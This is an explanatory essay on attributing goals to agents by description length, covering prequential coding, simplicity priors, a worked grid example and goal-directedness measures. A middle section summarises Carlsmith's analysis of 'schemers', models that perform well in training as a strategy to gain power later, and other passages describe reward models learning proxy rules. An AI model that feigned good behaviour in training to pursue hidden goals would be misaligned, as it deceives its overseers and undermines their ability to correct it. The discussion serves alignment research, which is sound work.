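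Finzi and colleagues describe the area as a heuristic for two reasons. First, it is the difference between two code lengths, each of which may be longer than necessary, so it may be too large or too small. Second, even if a program of that length exists, it may take too long to run. They also use a more rigorous method, requential coding, in which a teacher network generates labels for a student network. Apart from a small overhead, the code length depends only on how much the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's. For preferences, if the teacher gives option A a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5, encoding a choice takes about 0.53 bits plus the overhead. Once the two agree, it takes almost no bits, so random variation in the labels does not add to the code length.

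Finzi and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated patterns of cells, artificial reasoning tasks and natural datasets, none of which involved preference labels. The prequential estimates were typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly ranked the datasets in the same order. This gives some support for using the area to rank reward functions, but much less for using it as an exact count of bits. Each bit changes the prior odds by a factor of two, so an error of a few hundred bits could make those odds meaningless.

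### From simple shortcuts to longer goals

Marty and colleagues tested whether networks choose between rules as a total count of bits predicts. Suppose one rule takes L₁ bits to describe and leaves a loss of ℓ₁ per label, and a longer rule takes L₂ bits and leaves a lower loss, ℓ₂. The longer rule gives the shorter total once the number of labels exceeds

(L₂ − L₁) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

Suppose the person who dislikes factual errors judges a new set of pairs in which the shorter answer tends to have fewer errors. Suppose also that "shorter answers" predicts this person's choices with a loss of 0.6 bits per comparison (again an invented figure), against 0.5 for "fewer errors". Given the lengths in the table, an observer should attribute the wrong goal, "shorter answers", to this person until there are 194/0.1 = 1,940 comparisons.

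The test used images of digits instead of preferences. The networks classified digits as above or below 5, and could use a digit's shape, its colour or a small watermark. Colour was easy to learn but unreliable, while watermarks were informative but took many examples to memorise. Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's description length from its learning curve and predicted when networks would switch from one rule to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Near those points, the networks mixed the two rules instead of switching abruptly.

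With enough images, networks switched from the intended rule, which used the digit's shape, to one that used the watermarks. The watermarks predicted the training labels better but would fail in a new setting. If reward models behave in the same way, they might learn the habits of particular raters from a very large set of comparisons.

### Training as the description language

In the prequential code, the sender and receiver share the network's architecture, starting parameters and training procedure, none of which count toward the code length. Together, these act as the description language. Changing them changes how fast the network learns each goal, and therefore the goal's description length. Blier and Ollivier trained two versions of the same kind of image network on CIFAR-10, and the version with data augmentation and batch normalisation needed noticeably fewer bits to send the same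 labels than the version without them.

That network's predictions beat random guessing after about 1,000 labels, but the total message was longer than the uncoded labels until about 5,000. An observer with few comparisons might therefore find that a large network explains them worse than no reward function at all.

The invariance theorem does not limit the difference in description length between two training setups, because a list of preference labels, like a table, cannot contain an interpreter. Nothing guarantees that a few extra labels can make one network learn like another.

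Pretraining probably matters most. Many reward models start as language models already trained on large amounts of text. The receiver already has that knowledge, so its bits aren't counted, much like those of a feature dictionary left out of the total. If the network already represents factual accuracy, a few comparisons may be enough to connect that concept to the reward. A network that starts from random parameters has to learn the concept from the comparisons, so the same goal takes far more bits. The order of "shorter answers" and "fewer errors" in the invented example could reverse if the network had already learned a great deal about facts.

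Donoway and colleagues report results that support this. Teaching language models a skill first reduced the information they needed to learn a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The researchers tested arithmetic and reasoning on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They didn't test reward models, and they say that extending the method to preference training needs further work.

The paper also argues that one label can carry many bits about which rule is right, which is true of surprising labels. If a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely and only one predicts the observed choice, that choice identifies the rule, but coding the choice takes 10 bits. The paper also claims that the average information a label gives about the rule can exceed the label's entropy, which is impossible. A choice between two options gives at most 1 bit on average, so identifying one of 1,024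 equally likely goals takes at least ten comparisons on average, even if the network already represents all of them.

### Pointing to a concept

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) examines how many bits a goal adds to a network that already has the relevant concepts. The report is about whether training might produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. One argument that it might, from the AI researcher Evan Hubinger, assumes that competing models have the same knowledge of the world and planning ability and differ only in their goals. Many different long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, so training could select the simplest of them, whereas there is only one intended goal.

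Carlsmith first estimates how large the saving could be if each goal had to contain its own definition. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. That is at most a million parameters per concept, or a millionth of the model.

But a schemer also needs to understand honesty and reward to do well in training, so leaving these concepts out of its goal doesn't remove them from the model. The goal only needs a pointer to a concept that is already there. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may take more parameters to represent, but it isn't clear why "go for that" should be longer when "that" is *wabi-sabi* than when it is pleasure.

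A complex concept would have a longer address than a simple one if the model stored simple concepts at low addresses. In Carlsmith's illustration, pleasure is entry 15 in an internal database and *wabi-sabi* is entry 125,355, so their binary addresses have 4 and 17 digits. Even a model with 2^50 concepts would need only 50 bits per address. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal would save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion, which Carlsmith considers very small.

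Whether 50 bits is small depends on how training favours simplicity. If simple goals help only by freeing parameters for other uses, 50 parameters hardly matter. If training picks each goal with probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the goal's description length in bits, as an observer with a description-length prior assumes, a goal that is 50 bits shorter is about 10^15 times as likely to be picked. Carlsmith thinks Hubinger has something like the second account in mind, but does not take it for granted and finds the first more compelling.

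Carlsmith has other doubts about the argument. He is unsure when the constant in the invariance theorem is small enough to ignore. A real network may not store its goal in a separate place, and the extra reasoning that scheming requires may need its own parameters. The argument also seems to imply that models would learn strange goals. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up with that goal. Perhaps concepts that matter during training become easier to point to, but this would shorten the description of the intended goal as well. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be tiny.

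### What learned rewards depend on

A network's output may also depend on something its designers did not intend. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward in simple environments, then examined what the predictions depended on. Training on the true reward instead of people's preferences should have made the task easier.

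In one environment, an agent moved around an 11-by-11 grid and got a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which appeared in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner. The network received images from before and after each move. The true rule was to give a reward if the agent covered the block after the move. The network's output depended almost entirely on the second image, which suggests that it had instead learned to give a reward unless a goal block was visible. The agent hid the block when it reached the goal, so the two rules agreed throughout training.

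Michaud and colleagues confirmed this with images they made by hand. The network predicted a reward close to 1 when they removed the block, and close to 0 when they showed two blocks and put the agent on one of them.

The experiment did not measure description length, but its result fits the idea that a network's language differs from a person's. "Reach the goal block" is the more natural description in English. For a network that reads pixels, "no block is visible" may be simpler because the network can check it from one image without locating the agent. Both rules fit the training data, so something about the network or its training favoured the second.

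Another network learned to predict points in the Atari game Seaquest mostly by relying on the score display. It only had to detect that the digits had changed, not what they were. A network trained on the game Breakout relied on the ball instead, because Breakout updates its score one step too late to be useful. When Michaud and colleagues hid the score in Seaquest, the network's predictions became much noisier. A new agent trained on these noisy predictions still scored 540 points on average, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward.

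A wrong rule can therefore lead to fairly good behaviour. In the grid, agents trained on the mistaken reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even after Michaud and colleagues added a second goal block. They suggest that the difference would show if the grid contained an object that removed every goal block when the agent touched it. An agent following the network's reward function would go straight to that object, where it would earn nothing under the true reward.

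## One behaviour scored in several languages

The same record of behaviour can support different goals depending on the language used to describe the reward function, and a small grid can show the size of the difference. The figures are original calculations, not published results.

The grid has eight columns and eight rows, each numbered from 0 to 7, and (7,3) means the cell in column 7 and row 3. An agent can go left, right, up or down, or stay where it is, but moves off the grid are not available. It starts at (0,3), takes seven steps right and then stays at (7,3).

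An observer considers four goals. Each gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in one of its cells, and 0 for every other step:

- **Cell:** (7,3) alone
- **Column:** all eight cells of column 7
- **Scattered cells:** (0,6), (1,1), (2,4), (3,7), (4,0), (5,2), (6,5) and (7,3)
- **Chequerboard:** the 32 cells where the column and row numbers add up to an even number, including (7,3)

### Counting the bits

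A yes/no table takes one bit for each of the 64 cells, so every goal takes 64 bits.

The subset code uses 6.0 bits to encode the number of rewarded cells. Identifying which of the 64 cells are rewarded then takes another 6.0 bits for one cell, 32.0 bits for eight or 60.7 bits for 32.

The feature language has 17 features: one for each column, one for each row, and one for the chequerboard. A description gives the number of active features, which takes log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 bits, and then names them, which takes log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits each. Every active feature has a weight of 1.

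The programs use 16 symbols at 4 bits each: `and`, `or`, `not`, `=`, `+`, `mod`, `x`, `y` and the digits 0 to 7. Here `x` is the column, `y` is the row, and `mod` gives the remainder after a division. Each operator comes before the things it applies to, so a reader always knows where a program ends. Three of the goals have short programs:

| Goal | Program | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Column | `= x 7` | 3 |
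| Cell | `and = x 7 = y 3` | 7 |
| Chequerboard | `= mod + x y 2 0` | 7 |

The scattered cells need a list. Each cell takes seven symbols and seven `or`s join them, which makes 63 symbols. The totals in bits are:

| Goal | Yes/no table | Subset code | Features | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 64 | 12.0 | Not expressible | 28 |
| Column | 64 | 38.1 | 8.3 | 12 |
| Scattered cells | 64 | 38.1 | Not expressible | 252 |
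| Chequerboard | 64 | 66.7 | 8.3 | 28 |

The features cannot express a reward at (7,3) alone because any weights that raise that cell above the rest of its column also raise other cells in row 3. The nearest description, "column 7 plus row 3", takes 11.3 bits and gives a reward of 2 at (7,3) and 1 elsewhere in that column and row.

Some of these lengths depend on accidents of syntax. If the agent had walked along row 0 to the corner (7,0), the program `= + y 7 x` would describe that cell in 20 bits instead of 28, because the column number equals the row number plus 7 only in that corner.

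### Two goals that fit the walk equally well

Suppose, as before, that the agent takes a best action with probability 0.9. Whether the goal is the cell or the column, moving right is the only best action at each of the seven steps, so encoding the walk takes 1.1 bits.

The other two goals fit the walk badly. An agent with the chequerboard goal would stop on the first rewarded cell it reached, but this agent leaves three of them, so the walk takes 24.2 bits to encode under that goal. It takes 20.3 bits under the scattered-cells goal, because the agent passes beside (2,4) and (5,2) without stopping at either. The single-cell and chequerboard goals are equally long as programs, but the walk takes 23 fewer bits to encode under the single-cell goal.

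That leaves the cell and the column, and the walk gives no evidence for one over the other. An observer who uses the subset code prefers the cell by 26 bits, or odds of about 69 million to one. An observer who uses the programs prefers the column by 16 bits, or about 65,000 to one. An observer who uses the yes/no table has no preference.

An observer using the feature language also starts with the column, because the cell is not available in that language. "Column 7 plus row 3" predicts the same walk but takes 3 more bits than the column alone, so it is eight times less likely a priori.

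### How long the agent has to stand still

The evidence changes once the agent reaches (7,3). Staying there is the only best action if its goal is the cell, but going up or down is just as good if its goal is the column. Orseau and colleagues divide the probability equally among equally good actions, so staying has a probability of 0.9 if the goal is the cell and 0.3 if it is the column. Each stay therefore favours the cell by log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, whatever the error rate.

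For an observer who uses the programs, the odds change like this:

| Stays observed | Preferred goal | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Column | 65,536 to 1 |
| 5 | Column | 270 to 1 |
| 10 | Column | 1.1 to 1 |
| 11 | Cell | 2.7 to 1 |
| 20 | Cell | 53,000 to 1 |

Eleven steps of standing still reverse a preference that came entirely from the language. With the yes/no table, one such step is enough to put the cell ahead. With the features, two steps put "column 7 plus row 3" ahead of the column. Along row 3, that combined goal predicts the same behaviour as the cell, but elsewhere the predictions can differ. An agent that starts at (0,5) with the combined goal would go straight to row 3 to collect the row's smaller reward on the way, whereas an agent that wants only the cell could just as well go right first.

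Behaviour can also outweigh the 26 bits by which the subset code favours the cell. Suppose the agent steps up to (7,4) and stays there. Each of these actions would be a mistake if the agent's goal were the cell, so with an error rate of 0.1, each favours the column by 3.2 bits. The step up and eight stays add up to about 29 bits.

A different starting point also helps distinguish the cell from the column. If the agent starts at (0,5), moves two rows to reach row 3 and then goes right, the first two moves favour the cell by 7.5 bits. Three such walks outweigh the 16 bits by which the column's program is shorter, even if the record ends each time the agent arrives.

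These calculations depend on how the agent chooses between equally good actions. An agent that wants to be in the column might also slightly dislike moving. Staying would then be its only best action after it arrives, so repeated stays would not be evidence against this goal. The 16-symbol language cannot express a dislike of moving because it has no symbol for actions. Suppose a 17th symbol makes this possible, and the extra condition adds three symbols to the column's program. The new goal would take 24.5 bits and the cell 28.6, so the observer would keep preferring the new goal however long the agent stood still.

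### Adding one word

Suppose we add a primitive `at`, which takes a column and a row, to the programs. The cell goal becomes `at 7 3`, which has three symbols, like the column goal `= x 7`. There are now 17 symbols to choose from, so each takes 4.1 bits and both goals take 12.3 bits. The column goal loses its 16-bit advantage, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. The list of scattered cells also shrinks, from 252 bits to 127.

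This new word names a place, which is natural on a grid, but a word for "in column" would be just as natural. It would shorten the column's description to two symbols and put the column ahead again by about 4 bits.

*Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) describes patterns on a 4-by-4 board with programs that steer a pen. The language has six primitives: move forward, turn left, turn right, raise the pen, lower the pen, and run a subprogram then return to the position where it began. The program does not specify the pen's starting position.

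On the 8-by-8 grid, drawing the whole column in this language would take at least seven more moves than marking one cell. With six equally likely primitives, each move takes 2.6 bits, so the cell's description would be about 18 bits shorter. This language and the 16-symbol one are both small and reasonable, but their comparisons of the same two goals differ by 34 bits. Including the starting position would add the same number of bits to each goal and leave the difference unchanged.

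### Translation overhead that grows

For a single cell, the program takes 16 bits more than the subset code. That overhead is not a fixed amount. A program that lists k scattered cells needs seven symbols for each cell and k − 1 `or`s, so its length is 32k − 4 bits:

| Scattered cells | Subset code | Program | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 28 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 17.0 | 60 | 43.0 |
| 4 | 25.3 | 124 | 98.7 |
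| 8 | 38.1 | 252 | 213.9 |
| 16 | 54.8 | 508 | 453.2 |

The choice of language changes how much evidence an observer needs. Suppose a different agent starts on (0,6), one of the eight scattered cells, and stays there. With an error rate of 0.1, each stay gives 4.2 bits of evidence that the reward is on the scattered cells rather than on (7,3) alone. If these are the only two candidates, an observer using the subset code switches to the scattered-cell hypothesis after 7 stays, while an observer using the programs needs 54.

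The formula 32k − 4 is an upper limit, because some sets of cells follow an arithmetic rule that can be written as a much shorter program. Finding the shortest program for an arbitrary set would require a long search. If the language also allowed the yes/no table, the length would never be much more than 64 bits.

In the other direction, the overhead grows with the size of the grid. The chequerboard takes 28 bits as a program and 66.7 bits in the subset code. On a 16-by-16 grid, the program needs digits up to 15, which lengthens it to about 32 bits, and the subset code takes 260 bits.

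Researchers who study auctions and voting have proved that such overheads can grow without limit. They need compact languages for preferences because the number of possible bundles of goods doubles with every item. Nisan's *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions* compares two ways to write a bid. In an OR bid, the buyer lists bundles with prices and accepts any number of them that don't overlap. In an XOR bid, the buyer accepts at most one. If a buyer values each bundle at the number of items in it, an OR bid on m items needs m entries and an XOR bid needs 2^m, which for 20 items is 20 entries against about a million.

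The OR language cannot express some preferences, such as those of a buyer who wants one item and has no use for a second. An XOR bid can express any preference, but it is sometimes enormously long.

*Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2009) studies languages closer to a list of feature weights. A description is a list of logical conditions with weights, and the reward is the sum of the weights whose conditions hold. The languages differ in which conditions they allow.

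A reward of 1 if at least one of n properties holds can be written as one condition of length n in a language that allows "or". If the language allows only "and", the description needs 2^n − 1 conditions, or 1,023 for ten properties, with weights of 1 and −1 that cancel the excess when several properties hold. Uckelman and colleagues prove that this is the only way to write the reward in that language. If the language also allows "not", two conditions are enough: a constant reward of 1, and a penalty of 1 if none of the properties holds.

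Their hardest example is parity, which depends on whether the number of true properties is odd or even. The chequerboard is a simple case with two properties, "the column number is odd" and "the row number is odd". With n properties, a formula that freely combines "and", "or" and "not" needs at most n² mentions of a property. A weighted list of conditions that use only "and" and "not" needs at least 2^(c√n − 2) of them, where c is a fixed positive number and n is large enough. The proof has three steps:

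1. Separate the conditions that mention fewer than c√n properties from the longer ones. The short conditions alone must give the wrong reward in more than a quarter of all cases, however the writer chooses their weights.
2. The long conditions must correct these errors. But a condition that mentions many properties holds in few cases, at most 2^(n − c√n) of the 2^n.
3. Covering a quarter of the cases therefore takes at least 2^n / 4 divided by 2^(n − c√n), which is 2^(c√n − 2) long conditions.

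Uckelman and colleagues count one language as at least as succinct as another if translating into it increases a description's length at most polynomially, for example by squaring it. This standard is sensible for deciding whether a computer can store a preference, but it is much too loose for attributing goals, because a translation that turned 28 bits into 784 would meet it.

*A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) compares languages for statements such as "if I leave now, I prefer to fly" by what they can express, how briefly they express it, and how hard it is to answer questions about the resulting description. A longer description can be worth having if it makes those answers quick to compute.

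### Why the neural column is missing

The table of bits has no column for neural reward models because their description lengths cannot be calculated by arithmetic alone. The prequential estimate requires training a new network on pairs of cells for each goal, and the result would depend on several choices.

The first is the network's input. Suppose each cell has its own input, which is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. A standard network whose random starting weights treat all these inputs alike has no information about which cells are neighbours. On average, it would learn the column exactly as fast as the eight scattered cells, just as both have the same length in the subset code. If the network instead receives the column and row numbers, it can recognise column 7 with one threshold, and the column should be much easier to learn.

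The choice of pairs matters too. If the observer picks two different cells at random, only one pair in 32 includes (7,3), and the other pairs give no information about a reward in that cell alone. The learning curve would stay nearly flat and the area under it would be small, whether or not the network had learned the goal. For the chequerboard, about half the pairs contain one rewarded and one unrewarded cell.

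Program length may roughly predict the results. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) measures a concept's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest formula. It cites earlier experiments in which networks trained from scratch learned logical concepts more easily when their formulas were short, as people do. On the grid, the column has one operator, the cell and the chequerboard have three each, and the list of scattered cells has 31. These counts suggest an order for the description lengths, but not their sizes in bits.

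*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) shows how to build a network that carries out a given simple program, and gives an upper bound on the network's description length. It describes the network by a string of symbols, with a shorthand for repeated parts. If the program has length L and V variables, the description length is at most a constant times L³V², times a factor that depends on the size of the inputs. The constant is unspecified, and the bound applies to networks constructed from a program, which may be quite different from a network trained on comparisons.

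Kumar and colleagues' experiments show how much training can matter. They asked people to fill in hidden tiles so that each board followed a very simple rule, and collected the 500 most common boards. They trained a small network to reproduce the statistics of these boards and used it to generate control boards. In the main task, an agent uncovered tiles one at a time and tried to find all the red ones while uncovering as few white ones as possible.

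People did better on the boards that came from people than on the control boards. An agent trained on the human boards showed the opposite pattern, even though it had never seen a control board during training. Patterns that are simple for people were apparently not the simplest for this network.

The researchers then trained other agents to predict a description of the board while they played. Agents that predicted descriptions written by people did better on people's boards than on the control boards, as humans do. So did agents that predicted programs with learned library functions. Agents that predicted plain lists of red tiles still did better on the control boards, and those that predicted programs limited to the six primitives showed no significant difference. So how easily a network learns a pattern, and therefore the pattern's neural description length, can depend on what else the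 network learned to predict.

### Published comparisons

No published study appears to score one agent's behaviour in several of these languages and report the description length in bits for each; the existing comparisons measure other things.

Several papers concern what a language can express. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an agent's objective, including ordinary reward functions and temporal logic, and orders them by the objectives they can represent, but it does not compare description lengths. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) comes a little closer, noting that a reward table has one adjustable number for each possible observation, while a feature-based reward in one of its examples has only four.

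Other studies, such as Ramachandran and Amir's tests of different priors, change the language but measure something other than length. Sapora and colleagues compared reward programs with neural rewards. They argue that code is a good language for rewards because people can read and check it, which is a separate advantage from being short.

MacDermott and colleagues want to rule out utility functions tailored to fit whatever the agent did, so they let the observer restrict what the function can depend on, for example to states but not actions. This avoids counting bits. They mention a penalty for complex utility functions as the alternative. On the grid, restricting the function to states would exclude the reward for moving right but allow both the reward for the cell and the reward for the column.

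Xu and Rivera report a result similar to the grid example. When they changed their definition of a sparse reward in Taxi by raising the share of rewarded states from 1% to 10%, their classifiers rated all the policies they tested much closer to the sparse end.

Kumar and colleagues made the closest published comparison of description lengths. Each board in their study determines a reward function, because the agent gains 1 for uncovering a red tile and loses 1 for a white one, with a bonus for the last red tile and a penalty for choosing a tile twice. They described the 500 boards as lists of red tiles, in people's own words, as programs with the six primitives, and as programs that could also use learned functions. The study did not require anyone to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour.

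On average, people's descriptions were shorter than the lists, and the programs with learned functions were shorter than those without. Boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs, but only when the programs could use learned functions. The correlation was not significant with the six primitives alone, and the two correlations differed significantly (p = 0.0034). On one board, the program used a learned function for the shape that a person had called a "U shape".

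## Ways of choosing a language

In the grid example, the description of the single cell (7,3) was 26 bits shorter than that of column 7 in the subset code, but 16 bits longer when both were written as programs. An observer who has seen only the walk must either justify choosing one language or find a way to attribute a goal without choosing.

### Mixing several languages

An observer who can't decide between M languages can use all of them at once. If Lᵢ(R) is the length of reward function R in language i, an equal mix gives R the prior probability

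P(R) = (2^(−L₁(R)) + … + 2^(−L_M(R))) / M

A language that cannot express R contributes zero to the sum. The sum is at least as large as its largest term, so the length of R in the mix, −log₂ P(R), exceeds its shortest length in any of the languages by at most log₂ M bits. This bound is 1.6 bits for three languages and 10 bits for a thousand. Statisticians call this construction universal coding (the term is unrelated to universal programming languages), and Grünwald describes it as the concept underlying refined versions of the minimum description length principle.

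In an equal mix of the subset, feature and program codes, the cell takes 13.6 bits and the column takes 9.7. This gives the column an advantage of just under 4 bits, or odds of about 15 to 1. Three steps of standing still at (7,3) would reverse that advantage, compared with 11 steps under the program code alone.

The obvious objection is that the observer still has to decide which languages enter the mix:

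| Languages in the mix | Preferred goal | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subset code, features, programs | Column | 3.9 bits |
| Features, programs | Column | 19.8 bits |
| Subset code, programs | Column | 0.02 bits |
| All three, plus a two-bit code for four candidate cells | Cell | 6.2 bits |

The last row adds a short list of places that includes (7,3), much like Orseau and colleagues' list of four balloons. The list isn't contrived, but adding it changes the answer. A mix of languages in effect compares goals using the shortest description of each in any of the languages, so one language with a short word for a goal is enough to raise that goal's ranking.

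The weights need not stay equal. Suppose the observer mixes only the subset code and the programs, and the first agent's later behaviour makes it clear that it wanted a single cell. The subset code gave that goal a probability about 65,000 times higher than the programs did, so by Bayes' rule its weight rises by the same factor relative to theirs. For the next agent, the mix favours a cell over a column by 16 bits. Experience with many agents can therefore select a language if the agents resemble one another and their behaviour eventually distinguishes the candidate goals. It can't do so in the four-cell corridor, where behaviour never distinguishes them.

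Weights could also come from theory. Müller's random walk gives no stable weights for the full set of universal machines. For the smaller sets where it works, he proves that if machine C needs k extra bits to imitate machine D, then D has at least 2^(−k) times C's weight, so a machine that is easy to imitate can't have a negligible weight. But this bound applies only to machines that can imitate one another, which excludes tables and lists of features, and the weights are in general uncomputable.

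### Agreement across languages

A more cautious observer accepts an attribution only if it holds in every language tried. After the walk along row 3, this observer can't choose between the cell and the column, but can reject the chequerboard and the eight scattered cells, because the column beats both by at least 19 bits in all four languages. After 11 steps of standing still, the cell scores best in the table, the subset code and the programs. The feature language can't express the cell, so the observer must either drop that language or settle for "column 7 plus row 3".

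A single odd language can delay agreement for a long time. If some language describes the column in 1 bit and the cell in 1,000, the agent has to stand still 631 times before the cell scores better in that language too. If the observer admits every language, no finite record is enough for agreement. Admitting only c-reasonable languages excludes some contrived codes, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the description lengths of a goal and its negation then differ by at most c bits.

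Defenders can answer that a failure to agree is informative because it shows that the evidence doesn't support such a specific claim. The observer can then make a weaker claim. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines a behaviour class as a set of goals that lead to the same policy after every history that can occur. Behaviour gives exactly as much information about the goal as about its class. If a hundred goals produce only two observable behaviours, watching the agent provides at most 1 bit. Picking one of a hundred equally likely goals takes 6.6 bits, so at least 5.6 would have to come from somewhere else, such as the observer's language.

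Reporting the class avoids that dependence, but it may leave out what the observer most wanted to know. For example, "It wants cell 4 or it wants to move right" is accurate for the corridor, but someone about to build a longer one would need to know which of the two is true.

### The language people use

If attributions are meant for people, one natural standard is the language in which people find goals simple. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how people learn from goals of different complexity. In their main experiments, participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six images. In some blocks the feedback was "+1" or "+0". In others it was one of two pictures, and participants saw at the start of each trial which picture was the goal.

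The second of the six experiments tests compressibility directly. Eight figures varied in shape, colour and fill, and half of them were goals. In "compressible" blocks, one property separated the goals from the rest, such as all the goals being filled in. In "incompressible" blocks, participants had to consider all three properties. The 51 participants chose the right key more often in the compressible blocks (p = 0.002), although each goal figure appeared equally often in both.

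The other experiments mostly address the mechanism. People learned less well as the number of goal pictures in a block rose from one to four. They also learned less well from goal pictures than from points when the goal picture changed on every trial. When the goal stayed the same throughout, they started slowly and then caught up. Showing the goal pictures more often did not help, and changing whether a picture counted as a goal made learning worse. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people hold a goal in working memory until they find a short rule for it, then move the rule to long-term memory, which frees capacity for the task. Consistent with this, people who recognised goal pictures faster in a condition also tended to learn better in it.

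These results rank the rules by difficulty without giving a number of bits, but they still count against some languages. Both kinds of block have four goals among eight figures, so the subset code gives both rules 9.3 bits and predicts no difference in difficulty. A programming language with words for the three properties puts them in the right order. But in that language, the paper's example of an incompressible rule is only six symbols long: `not = circle and full orange`. The rule's goals are three of the four circles and one cross, and it is incompressible only for a reader without a short way to combine properties.

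The case for human coding is fairly good when the agent is a person. If people shorten their goals to pursue them, a bias towards goals that people find short will often be accurate. Molinaro and Collins connect this with "value capture", the tendency to drift from a rich value to a simple measure of it. An observer who concludes that someone wants a high step count rather than good health may then be right about what the person now pursues. The evidence is limited because the experimenters supplied highly simplified goals and recruited all participants through one university's participant pool.

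Other agents may not share this coding. Michaud and colleagues' image network, for example, learned a rule about whether a goal block was visible, whereas a person would have thought of reaching the block. Language models learn from human text, so their coding could be closer to people's. Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B picked up useless keys because training had taught it to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a language with a short word for "key" suits that model, but the word would mean nothing to an agent that had only seen grids.

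### Fixing a class of candidate goals

Another option is to stop counting the bits in the reward function. The observer fixes a class of candidate goals and asks only how well the best of them predicts the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues do this with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a policy π and a utility function U, which plays the role of the reward function here, the calculation has three steps:

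1. For every level of expected utility that some policy can reach, find the policy that reaches it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. This gives a model of an agent that wants U at each level of competence.
2. Choose the model π′ that best predicts what π does.
3. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[Σ (log π′(action) − log(1/number of actions))]

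In a Markov decision process, each model gives an action a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's expected return, adjusted for future randomness, and β measures competence. Searching over models therefore means searching over β.

Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, the best β is log 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The score is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, per choice. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. The score measures how much shorter the description of each choice becomes when the goal is known, not counting the bits needed to describe the goal.

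Unlike the L1 penalty, the score doesn't change if the observer shrinks the rewards. It also doesn't change if the utilities are reversed, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as goal-directed by this measure as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

When the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score of any function in the chosen class. The researchers tested both versions in CliffWorld, a windy 4-by-10 grid where the agent has to reach a goal at the end of the top row without stepping onto the cliff along that row. They computed optimal policies for goal regions of different sizes. For the unknown utility, they searched over neural networks that assign a number to each state:

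| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With more goal squares, more policies do well by the true reward, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The small rise at four squares breaks this trend, and the paper does not discuss it. The second score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its path better than the true reward does. MEG therefore attributes a narrower goal to the agent than the one the researchers used to compute the policy. The method guarantees only a lower bound, and in the first row the best reward found scores below the true one, presumably because the search missed the true reward.

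In another test, the agent took random actions a fixed share of the time. At 10%, the true reward scored only 2.4 and the best reward found scored 26.1. This is probably because mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare under the model, whereas these agents made large and small mistakes equally often. The attribution thus depends on the assumed pattern of errors as well as on the class.

Fixing a class of reward functions is like using a language in which every function in the class has the same length and every other function has infinite length. In the 8-by-8 grid, an observer who allows only functions of the column number will attribute column 7 to the agent as its goal, however long the agent stands still. An observer who allows any function of the cell will switch to (7,3) after the agent stays still once, as with the yes/no table. Allowing functions of the agent's own actions can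 give every deterministic policy the maximum score, and leaving out the variable the agent cares about can make MEG misleadingly low, as MacDermott and colleagues note.

The scores can't determine which class to use either, because enlarging a class never lowers its score. Choosing by score would need a penalty for larger classes, which reintroduces description length. A related theorem shows that MEG can't separate means from ends. If an agent can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, its MEG score for tomorrow's outcome is at least as high as its score for next week's.

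An advantage of this approach is that a list of variables is easy to state and criticise, and outside knowledge sometimes supplies it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable first guesses about what an animal wants. There is no such list for language models. "Reduce training loss" is a candidate, but it may be as remote from what a model represents as "maximise genetic fitness" is from what an animal thinks about. An observer who guesses the wrong list will get no warning. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), which trains a network to infer desires, beliefs and goals from partial paths, cannot learn goals outside its predefined set.

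### Goals relative to an observer

Every method so far leaves some choice to the observer, and some philosophers conclude that no observer-independent answer exists. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. Several attributions can each predict well in a different context, so all of them are justified. On this view, a score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it, rather than a property of the system.

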